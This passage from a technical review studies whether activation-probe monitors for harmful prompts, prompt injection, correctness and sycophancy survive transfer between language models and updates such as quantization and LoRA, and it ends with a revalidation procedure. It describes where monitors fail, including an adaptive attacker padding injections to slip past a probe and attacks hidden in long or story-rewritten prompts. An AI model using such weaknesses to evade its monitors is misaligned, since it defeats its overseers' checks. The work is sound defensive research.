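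The raw probes average near chance, but their individual scores vary widely. When transferred from Llama to Mistral on SciQ, the raw probe for the correct option scored 0.196 and the one for the chosen option scored 0.695. The random directions in Cadile's empathy study varied similarly. In a variant of the safety test where each model judged its own reply, raw probes averaged 0.639, but individual results were uncertain by as much as 0.14.

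Using the angles didn't make transfer work in every direction. On BeaverTails, the probe from Mistral had an AUROC of 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the probe from Llama had 0.829 on Mistral. Mistral was a poor source for most targets there. It also had the highest rate of unsafe replies, 12 percent against 2 to 7 percent for the other models. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the positive class is, so the higher rate alone can't explain the failure, but Mistral's unsafe replies may also have differed in kind.

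Similarity scores did not predict which transfers would work. Across 90 combinations of model pair, safety dataset and random seed, the agreement between two models' tables of anchor angles had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the AUROC of the borrowed probes. Linear CKA was not a reliable predictor either.

Another experiment suggests that these probes rely on fairly coarse information. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and matched the anchors between two models by their angles to one another. They recovered only 21 percent of the 600 matches, compared with 0.2 percent by chance. The borrowed safety probes still reached 0.790, down from 0.832 when all the matches were known. Many of the wrong matches were presumably between similar texts. A probe that works despite such swaps can't depend much on fine distinctions between anchors.

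### TruthfulQA on Llama-3.2-3B

The low TruthfulQA average comes mostly from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. On two-option questions, every borrowed probe was near chance on this model, with an average AUROC of 0.464. The model's own probe was strong, so the information is present. The label can't be the problem either, because the correct option is the same for every model, so the borrowed probes must be reading the wrong direction.

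The failure may come from the target model rather than the map. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8 percent of these questions correctly, the lowest of the six models. Across all trivia tasks and targets, the target's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the performance of borrowed probes for the correct option. Bakker and Louizos take this as a sign that transfer is unreliable for weak targets.

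A more specific explanation is that the borrowed probes partly detect the option the model is about to choose. In an accurate source model, the chosen option is usually the correct one, so a probe trained to find the correct option can detect the chosen one instead. Probes for the chosen option transfer almost perfectly. If the target model is often wrong, a correctness probe that relies on the model's choice would mark those wrong choices as correct.

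Results from three sizes of Llama on MMLU fit this explanation fairly well. Rows show which model the probe came from, and columns show which model it was run on.

| Source | 1B target | 8B target | 70B target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The 1B model's probe works far better on the 70B model than on the 1B model itself. This would be expected if the probe detects the model's choice, because the larger model chooses correctly more often, but it would be odd if the probe detected truth directly. Probes from the larger models perform at chance on the 1B model. Even the 1B model's own probe reaches only 0.682, so the information is also partly missing from that model.

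The explanation doesn't account for all the results. A probe that read only the chosen option should score about 0.56 on Llama-3.2-3B, not 0.46, and the 70B probe should do better on the 8B model than it does. Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes from larger models rely on richer distinctions that a small model lacks or encodes differently. One could separate the two explanations by scoring borrowed probes only on questions that the target model answers wrongly, which are also the questions that matter for detecting false answers. One would then check whether the probes favor the correct option or the one the target chose.

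### Mathematics on GPT-OSS-20B

The clearest failure is on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that was outside the original pools. Borrowed probes that predict whether a solution will be correct reached an AUROC of 0.524 on it, or 0.531 when trained on half as many examples. Probes trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.787 and 0.785. These native probes also take angles to anchors as input, so the angles still contain the information, but the borrowed weights combine them in a way that doesn't work for this model.

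GPT-OSS is the only model in the mathematics test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. Bakker and Louizos say this design may have contributed to the failure, but they can't separate its effect from that of other differences. The design doesn't prevent transfer in general, since borrowed probes for the correct trivia option averaged 0.944 on the same model.

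A simpler possible explanation is that the probe was applied to different kinds of text. It averages activations over the first 128 tokens of a response. GPT-OSS ran at medium reasoning effort, so those tokens were probably rough working, while the source models were already writing out a solution in theirs.

The label may also differ between models, because they don't all solve the same problems. Bakker and Louizos don't report how often GPT-OSS and the source models fail on the same ones. A difference in success rate doesn't by itself prevent transfer. In the original pool, Llama-3.1-8B solved 43 percent of the problems and the other three models solved 81 to 85 percent, yet borrowed probes worked reasonably well.

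Correctness probes can fail on a new dataset even within the same model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) transferred probes between three datasets within each model and compared their accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the more common label. The Llama probes kept 81 percent of their margin over this baseline, but the Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than the baseline on average. "Correctness" may therefore correspond to something general in one model and to dataset-specific patterns in another, so it would be sensible to test a probe on a second dataset before transferring it to another model.

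Retraining also changes how to read the safety results on new targets. On Toxic-chat, borrowed probes scored 0.669 on GPT-OSS and 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B, while native probes scored 0.731 and 0.869. Borrowed probes therefore retained 73 percent of the native probes' above-chance performance on GPT-OSS and 61 percent on Gemma. This suggests that much of the trouble on GPT-OSS, where the borrowed score was lower, is that the label is hard to read there even with a native probe. The Gemma figure is uncertain by about 0.11 AUROC, so the order of the two models could easily change. The BeaverTails results for new targets are noisier still, because only 1 to 5 percent of replies were unsafe, or about two to ten in a test set of 200.

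### Labels that depend on the model

Some labels describe the input, such as whether a prompt asks for malware, and others describe the model's behavior, such as whether it will solve a problem. Sadeghi and Becker use both kinds. Their truth labels for TruthfulQA describe the text. For PopQA, a set of factual questions, they collect six answers per question from each model and record whether any is correct, so the same question can be labeled positive for one model and negative for another.

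Bakker and Louizos's safety labels fall between the two. Models write different replies to the same prompt, so their labels differ, but the rule for labeling a reply is the same, and the probe reads the reply being labeled.

Alpman and Altun directly tested a behavior label, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user. An example is positive if the model changes its answer to match the user's stated view. They built 300 training and 300 test prompts from 32 claims and tested 12 directed pairs from four models. Transfer through a rotation lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-shift probes. Mean-shift probes for harmful requests lost almost nothing under the same method.

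To find out why, they computed four AUROCs:

- (a) the source probe on the source's activations, scored against the source's labels
- (b) the same probe on the same activations, scored against the target's labels
- (c) the carried probe on the target's activations, scored against the target's labels
- (d) the target's own probe, scored against the target's labels

The total loss then splits into three parts:

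(d) − (c) = [(d) − (a)] + [(a) − (b)] + [(b) − (c)]

The first bracket measures whether one model's behavior is easier to predict than the other's. It averages to zero here because each model serves equally often as source and target. The second bracket changes only the labels, so Alpman and Altun call it label shift. The third moves the probe while keeping the labels fixed, and they call it direction loss.

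They ran the calculation on all 300 test prompts and on those where the user's view went against both models' own answers.

| Prompts and probe | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) | Label shift | Direction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against both models, mean-shift | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.913 | 0.113 | 0.002 |
| Against both models, logistic | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 0.907 | 0.193 | 0.188 |
| All prompts, mean-shift | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 0.781 | 0.023 | 0.051 |
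| All prompts, logistic | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 0.822 | 0.126 | 0.071 |

In the first row, label shift makes up 98 percent of the loss. On those prompts, two models' labels matched 70 percent of the time. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.26. It is calculated as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and 70 percent is not much above the roughly 59 percent expected by chance for models that change their answers this often. Alpman and Altun conclude that the mean-shift probe fails here because the models behave differently, not because the map loses its direction.

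The split is less clear in the other rows. On all 300 prompts, direction loss makes up 69 percent of the mean-shift probe's loss, and both parts of the loss are substantial for logistic probes in both sets. Even in the first row, the 95 percent interval for direction loss runs from −0.045 to 0.043. The 98 percent figure is much too precise for a sample of 32 claims and four models.

### What a direction loss of zero means

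The decomposition is also hard to interpret. Suppose two models answer A or B equally often and agree on 70 percent of questions. A source probe perfectly detects that the source is about to answer A, so (a) is 1.0. The same outputs have an AUROC of 0.70 when scored against the target's answers, so (b) is 0.70. If a map carries the probe over faithfully, the probe perfectly detects that the target is about to answer A, so (c) is 1.0. The formula then gives a label shift of 0.30 and a direction loss of −0.30, even though the probe transferred perfectly.

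Disagreement between labels therefore doesn't have to hurt a probe that reads the model's own state. Bakker and Louizos's probes for the chosen option are an example. Llama-3.2-3B and the other five models differ enough in accuracy on two-option TruthfulQA that they must answer at least 15 percent of questions differently on average, yet borrowed probes still predicted the target model's choice with an average AUROC of 0.970.

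A direction loss near zero in the sycophancy test thus means that the carried probe predicts the target's behavior from the target's activations no better than the original probe predicts it from the source's activations. If the probe detected an inclination to give in, and the map carried that faithfully, (c) should rise from 0.80 toward 0.91. More likely, the part of the probe that transfers detects something about the prompt that affects all the models, such as how doubtful the claim is.

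The agreement figure supports the same conclusion. If two models change their answers equally often, a perfect yes-or-no predictor of one model's changes would predict the other's with an AUROC of (1 + κ)/2, which is 0.63 when κ is 0.26. The mean-shift probe's AUROC of 0.80 is well above this, so its graded scores must carry information relevant to both models.

A low κ therefore rules out reusing the source's labels and limits a probe that detects features of the input, but it doesn't limit a probe that detects the target's own state. For behavior labels, retraining may also be easier than it sounds, because collecting them often requires no human judgment. To label sycophancy, for example, one can run the target with and without the user's stated view and compare its answers.

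### Anchor angles or a rotation

Alpman and Altun also reran Bakker and Louizos's method on their own tasks and got much worse results than the original study. The median AUROC over four tasks, with 600 anchors and all 30 model pairs, was as follows.

| Method | Logistic probe | Mean-shift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Procrustes), one layer | 0.820 | 0.878 |
| Angles to anchors, all layers | 0.712 | 0.706 |

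With anchor angles, transferred logistic probes reached about 52 percent of native above-chance AUROC, compared with 85 to 99 percent in the original study, though the two studies differ in nearly every respect. On XSTest, with thresholds set for about 5 percent false alarms, logistic probes caught 51 percent of unsafe prompts after a rotation and 6 percent with anchor angles.

| | Original study | Rerun |
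|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 300 or 600 texts from the task's own training data | 600 encyclopedia sentences from SQuAD |
| Tasks | Trivia options, safety of replies, correctness of solutions | Harmful requests, unsafe prompts, true answers, hard and easy mathematics problems |
| Models | Mostly Llama, Mistral and Qwen | Qwen, Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 |
| Reported result | Best source according to other source models | Median over all pairs |

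The choice of source explains only part of the gap, since the original method keeps 76 to 98 percent even without calibration. The models also overlap, as both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Differences between the tasks matter too. Both studies use mathematics problems, but one trains probes to predict whether the model will solve a problem and the other whether the problem is hard. In multiple-choice trivia, a probe can also rely on the option the model is about to choose, a signal that transfers unusually well.

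Anchors are probably the largest difference. An unsafe request and a similar harmless one may lie at almost the same angles to a set of encyclopedia sentences. A rotation also depends on its anchors, but it gives the probe a full activation instead of a list of 600 angles. Unlabeled texts resembling each task helped the rotation a little. They might help angles more, but Alpman and Altun didn't test that.

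Better-matched anchors may not help, however. When Bakker and Louizos changed both the model and the safety dataset, they tried drawing half the anchors from each dataset. The calibrated average fell from 0.750 to 0.704, although the probes caught more unsafe replies in the harder direction.

Joining the layers without rescaling them is another weakness. If activations in one layer are ten times as long as in another, that layer counts about a hundred times as much in the dot products that determine the angle. Which layers dominate can vary by model. Scaling each layer to equal length raised the rerun's logistic result from 0.712 to 0.735, so the lack of rescaling explains only a small part of the gap. Using similarities at a single layer did slightly better, at about 0.75.

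In an earlier comparison on 12 pairs, the rotation's lead depended on the task and the probe. With logistic probes at a fixed penalty, similarities at one layer beat the rotation on TruthfulQA (0.746 against 0.733) and MATH-500 (0.777 against 0.744). The rotation scored much higher (0.85 against 0.61) when the probe was trained on one prompt-injection dataset and run on another.

The rerun shows that its version of the method works within a single model, where probes reached 0.75 to 0.98, but it doesn't reproduce any of the original transfer results. The original study didn't compare the method with a rotation. For monitoring prompts with neutral anchors, the evidence favors the rotation, which also takes much less computation because the angles require activations from every layer. Nobody has compared the two using anchors drawn from the task itself, but Bakker and Louizos's anchor activations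 would be enough to fit the rotations for that comparison.

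## Reusing a monitor after the model changes

Step 5 of the argument is that we can trust a monitor on the new model because it worked on the old one. The evidence so far mostly concerns whether a carried-over probe ranks positive examples above negative ones. A monitor also needs a threshold, and it has to work on far more varied text than a test set contains. How much of the old validation still counts depends first on how the model changed.

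### Quantization, fine-tuning and replacement

Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values and a 4-bit weight only 16. Rounding keeps each weight close to its original value and has no tendency to change the model's coordinates, so a probe's direction should still work on the quantized model.

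Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data. The usual way to do this with fewer resources is LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA, called an adapter, so the model computes with W + BA. B has r columns and A has r rows. With r = 16 and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model starts with its old coordinates and drifts away from them during fine-tuning, because training improves the outputs without keeping any probe's direction fixed.

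A separately trained replacement doesn't keep the old model's coordinates at all, so copied probe weights perform at about chance. The monitor then needs either a map between the two models' representations or new labels to train a new probe.

### Frozen probes after twelve updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and tested them again after twelve kinds of model update. One monitor detects harmful requests, another personal information, and a third high-stakes situations in templated prompts. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separates unsafe from safe prompts in XSTest. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five copies of each on different subsamples.

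Five of the updates were quantization methods. Three were LoRA adapters, trained for general instruction following, for safety, and for removing personal information. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was a QLoRA safety adapter, trained on top of a 4-bit model. Three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 "cells", or combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and copy.

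Duan counted a loss of at least 0.05 AUROC as a large drop, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit weights (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
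| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization caused large drops in 16 of 840 cells, or 1.9 percent. The two LoRA rows are nearly identical because merging only adds BA to W in advance. The loss therefore comes from the changed weights, not from how the adapter runs.

The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight trained adapters, four for each model. Duan's confidence intervals, such as 40 to 47 percent for LoRA, treat the cells as independent, so they are too narrow. In a separate check, three safety adapters trained from different seeds had median losses within 0.024 of one another, but this is weak evidence about other training data or longer training. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite these limitations.

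Duan's conclusion that QLoRA is especially damaging is less well supported. The QLoRA row contains only safety adapters, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of adapter. Harmfulness probes degraded mainly after safety training and stayed fairly stable after privacy training, so the difference could come from the safety training rather than from QLoRA. A fair comparison would use only the safety adapters for both methods.

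The monitors differed from one another about as much as the updates did. In this table, recall is the share of positive examples that the probe flags when it also flags 1 percent of negative ones.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
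| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

These figures include the quantization cells, which are a third of the total but contain only 16 of the 768 large drops. The privacy probes must therefore have had large drops in at least 82 percent of their fine-tuning cells. They also make up 179 of the 231 unusable probes, partly because they started closer to 0.70.

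Duan suggests that the presence of a particular name or number is a fine detail, stored along low-variance directions that training easily disturbs. Alternatively, the privacy adapters may have changed exactly what the privacy probes detect. This second explanation fits poorly with the refusal result, since safety training left the refusal-compliance probes mostly intact. Duan didn't test either explanation.

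### The signal moves but survives

Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to test whether fine-tuning had erased the monitored properties. The median retrained probe recovered 98 percent of the lost AUROC. The updated models still represented the properties, but the frozen probes' directions no longer matched them.

Probes on the model's replies may degrade faster than probes on prompts. In 12 cells, a small sample, the typical loss was 0.082 AUROC for reply probes and 0.030 for prompt probes. Fine-tuning is meant to change replies, so a larger shift there isn't surprising.

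Duan also tried to predict the losses from information available before the update, such as the type of update, the layer, and how well the probe separated the classes on the old model. For an unseen family of updates, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real losses, compared with 0.58 from looking up the average loss of similar cells. For an unseen model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, so a predictor fitted on two models did little better than the lookup on a third. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which monitors to recheck first, but warns against using them instead of a recheck.

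### Realignment without labels

Duan repairs monitors using mapped transfer between two versions of one model. A map fitted on unlabeled prompts converts the updated model's activations to the original model's at the same layer, and the same map works for every monitor at that layer.

Duan tested this on 216 cells covering three fine-tuning updates. The probe had not degraded enough to need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired all the other 111. A random rotation, or a map fitted on mismatched pairs of activations, made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

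The score of 111 out of 111 is partly due to a lenient standard, which doesn't require the repaired monitor to be nearly as good as the old one. A cell counted as repaired if the map recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would pass the first test at 0.85. Read literally, it would pass the second with no improvement, because its AUROC never fell below 0.70.

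The reported AUROCs are well above the standard. Privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Harmfulness probes returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. But Duan describes the privacy figures as the "best" label-free results. If this means the best of several maps, chosen by AUROC on the test set, then the choice required labels. Duan also doesn't report recall at a low false-alarm rate after the repair, which an operator would most want to know.

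Realignment also requires the old model's activations, which a company can save before it retires the model. The activations for 600 anchor texts at one layer of width 4,096 take up only about 5 megabytes at 16 bits per number.

### Anchor angles after fine-tuning

Bakker and Louizos ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, using probes that detect unsafe XSTest prompts. They fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 refusal examples and compared ordinary probes with probes that read angles to anchor texts. The anchor probes kept using the anchors' activations from before the update. The table gives the range of average AUROC changes, in hundredths, across the LoRA and QLoRA updates.

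| Model | Ordinary probe | Angles, one layer | Angles, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −8.0 to −9.8 | −4.0 to −7.4 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.8 to −8.1 | −6.5 to −13.0 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

Quantization alone changed every score on the 7B model by less than half a point. On the 3B model, ordinary probes lost 2 to 4 points, mostly at one layer, and the six-layer angle probes lost 0.3 points.

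Bakker and Louizos conclude that angles to anchors make probes more robust to updates. But the angles may not be the reason, because single-layer angle probes did worse than ordinary ones on the 7B model (middle column). The benefit may come from joining six layers, so that damage at one layer matters less. An ordinary probe trained on all six layers together would distinguish the two explanations, but they didn't include one.

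They also tried running the anchors through the updated model. If fine-tuning had only rotated the activations, this step would have canceled the change exactly. On the 7B model, the step roughly halved the losses of single-layer probes. On the 3B model with 512 training examples, it increased the losses of six-layer probes from about 3.5 points to about 6. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed how prompts lie relative to one another, which no rotation can undo.

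These results also complicate two of Duan's findings. Duan's most stable monitor came from XSTest, but here ordinary probes for the same kind of prompt lost 5 to 10 points after refusal training. A monitor that is stable under one fine-tuning run may degrade under another with different data. With matched training data, QLoRA was not consistently worse than LoRA. On the 7B model, LoRA did more damage with 256 examples and QLoRA did slightly more with 512.

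### How many labels a transferred probe is worth

When a separately trained model replaces the old one, developers can transfer the old probe or train a new one on a few labeled examples. Alpman and Altun compared the two approaches on six target models. In the table, the transferred probes are mean-shift probes mapped to the new model by a rotation fitted on 600 neutral sentences. The other columns give the AUROC of the best new probe for each number of labels.

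| Task | Transferred | 4 labels | 8 labels | 16 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| XSTest | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.802 | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.817 | 0.881 |
| MATH-500 | 0.778 | 0.615 | 0.673 | 0.724 | 0.780 |

Alpman and Altun interpolate between such columns to estimate that a transferred probe is worth about 57 labels on MATH-500, 21 on TruthfulQA, 19 on hh-rlhf and no more than 4 on XSTest. Another run gave 53, 13, 28 and 6, so these estimates are rough. Averaging probes from several source models raised the value to more than 64 labels on hh-rlhf and MATH-500.

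Transferring a probe saves a modest number of labels. On all four tasks, a new probe trained on 64 labeled examples was at least as good as one transferred from a single source. Transfer makes most sense when labels are very hard to get, or when a monitor has to work on the day the model changes. Alpman and Altun also tried combining the two approaches by starting from the transferred direction and adjusting it with up to 16 labels, but this clearly beat using either alone on only one task, TruthfulQA.

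Another option is a classifier that reads the text itself, which still works after the model changes. A small text encoder scored 0.73 on XSTest, compared with 0.97 for the transferred probes. On 100 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, an injection detector built on the same encoder gave 43 false alarms, while the transferred probe gave none. Alpman and Altun wrote those prompts themselves with AI help, so they may not represent real traffic.

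### Setting the threshold

Alpman and Altun used harmless text from a prompt-injection dataset to choose a threshold that should flag 5 percent of benign prompts. At that threshold, the transferred probes flagged 31 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest.

Native probes also flagged 27 percent, so most of the excess did not come from the transfer. XSTest's safe prompts were written to look unsafe, and they score higher than ordinary harmless text on any model. A threshold is valid only for the kind of text used to set it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) concerns a related problem, the threshold and error rates of a frozen probe after an update.

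When Alpman and Altun set the threshold on half of the safe XSTest prompts instead, the transferred probes flagged 5.0 percent of the other half. They caught 81 percent of unsafe prompts, compared with 86 percent for native probes. Only the 81 percent recall is informative about whether the transferred probes work. Even random scores would hit the target false-positive rate on average, because both halves of the safe prompts come from the same pool.

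A small calibration set also leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. Each half contained 125 safe prompts, and in about one split out of twenty the actual rate was above 10 percent. Very low rates need many more prompts. If we set the threshold at the highest of n benign scores, a new benign prompt from the same source will exceed it with probability

1 / (n + 1)

on average. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires at least 999 benign prompts. With 125, the only threshold that guarantees an average rate of at most 1 percent is the very highest score, and it reduced the transferred probes' recall to 48 percent.

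Benign traffic is easier to collect than attacks because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless. But when the threshold is set for a very low false-alarm rate, someone should read the highest-scoring examples to check for attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, those attacks barely affect a threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but they can completely determine one set for 0.1 percent.

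### Losses that AUROC hides

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. A simple model shows how much this can hide. Suppose the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, with averages D standard deviations apart. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then

AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

recall at 1 percent false alarms = Φ(D − 2.33)

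With D = 4, the AUROC is 0.998 and recall is 95 percent at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Suppose an update turns the feature's direction by 44 degrees, the average angle between old and new coordinate axes in McCann's two Pythia checkpoints. If activations vary equally in all directions, D falls to 2.88. The AUROC falls only to 0.979, but recall falls to 71 percent if the operator resets the threshold to keep false alarms at 1 percent. With the old threshold, the monitor would still catch 87 percent of positive examples, but false alarms would rise to about 4 percent.

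In real tests too, AUROC can fall slightly while recall at a fixed false-alarm rate falls much more. Duan's high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 AUROC but 11.7 points of recall at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. These recall figures are noisy, because a typical test set had about 150 negative examples and the threshold depended on one or two of them. When Bakker and Louizos moved mathematics probes to other models, the probes lost 0.04 AUROC but 10 points of recall at a 10 percent false-alarm rate.

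Averaging over monitors also hides individual failures. After LoRA, about one probe in seven had become unusable, even though the median loss was only 0.037.

### What production demands

Kramár and colleagues developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Real attacks are rare, so when choosing a threshold they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They set thresholds on different kinds of text from those they used to measure errors, because using the same kind for both makes probes look more accurate than they are.

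When attacks are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. One of Alpman and Altun's transferred probes caught 85 percent of prompt injections at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 prompts contain 100 attacks. The probe would catch 85 of them and also flag 999 harmless prompts, so only about 8 percent of its alarms would be real.

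A probe can fail on long prompts even when the model has not changed. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14 percent of attacks in short prompts, but 99 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code. A few suspicious tokens hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands. The probe Kramár and colleagues prefer uses the highest average over any ten neighboring tokens. It missed 3 percent of the attacks in long prompts, but 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

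Their better probes are small neural networks instead of single weight vectors. One can still fold a linear map into such a probe, because its first operation is a matrix multiplication. But most of the transfer experiments described so far read only the last token or averaged over many tokens. A probe that takes the highest score anywhere in a prompt needs a map that works at every position, since one badly mapped token could cause a false alarm.

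Alpman and Altun also tested an adaptive attacker, which had 20 tries at adding text to an injection to get it past a transferred probe. The AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but recall at a 1 percent false alarm rate fell to 50 percent, compared with 83 percent for a native probe. On documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden instructions, transferred probes scored 0.72 to 0.76 and a native probe trained on short texts scored 0.77, so the problem was the length of the text, and the transfer added little to it.

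Kramár and colleagues use a cascade in which the probe classifies prompts it scores very high or very low, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to the language model gave fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. After a model change, a company with such a system could temporarily send more prompts to the language model, because that classifier reads the text rather than the new model's activations.

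### Revalidating a monitor

The evidence supports taking the following steps in order after a model is fine-tuned or replaced. After quantization, it is usually enough to run the fourth step quickly on the frozen monitor.

1. If the labeled texts still exist, run them through the new model and train a new probe. This is cheap, and it avoids every problem with maps. If the label describes the model's own behavior, collect it again from the new model, because two models may behave differently on the same prompt. Then set the threshold and test the monitor as in the third and fourth steps.

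2. If the labeled texts are gone, fit a map on unlabeled texts that resemble the monitor's inputs, in the chat format used in deployment. A rotation and a mean-shift probe are a sensible default between separately trained models, since that probe depends least on the low-variance directions that models share poorly. The old probe has to work well on the old model to begin with.

3. Set the threshold again on benign traffic from the deployment itself, run through the new model. Use enough prompts for the false-alarm rate that the monitor has to meet.

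4. Test the complete monitor on a small labeled set from the new model, with the threshold fixed beforehand. Include long prompts, conversations and disguised requests if the monitor will face them, and report recall and false alarms separately for each.

The labeled set needn't be large to catch a serious failure. With 100 positive examples and a true recall of 80 percent, the estimate will usually be within 8 points. Such a set is also big enough to train a new probe, and given Alpman and Altun's figures, it makes sense to train one on part of the set and compare it with the transferred probe on the rest. If the old model is still running, both monitors can score the same traffic, and the prompts on which they disagree are good candidates for labeling. Those prompts make a poor sample for estimating recall, though, because they were chosen for being difficult.

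The fourth step is necessary even when the two models have a high CKA or the map fits the anchors closely, because we compute both numbers without knowing which inputs are positive. CKA was 0.999 for the constructed pair in which one model lacked the monitored feature, and the maps that fitted Alpman and Altun's anchors best did not transfer probes best. Neither number depends on the threshold. Even a native probe, which needs no map, flagged 27 percent of safe prompts when its threshold came from the wrong kind of text.
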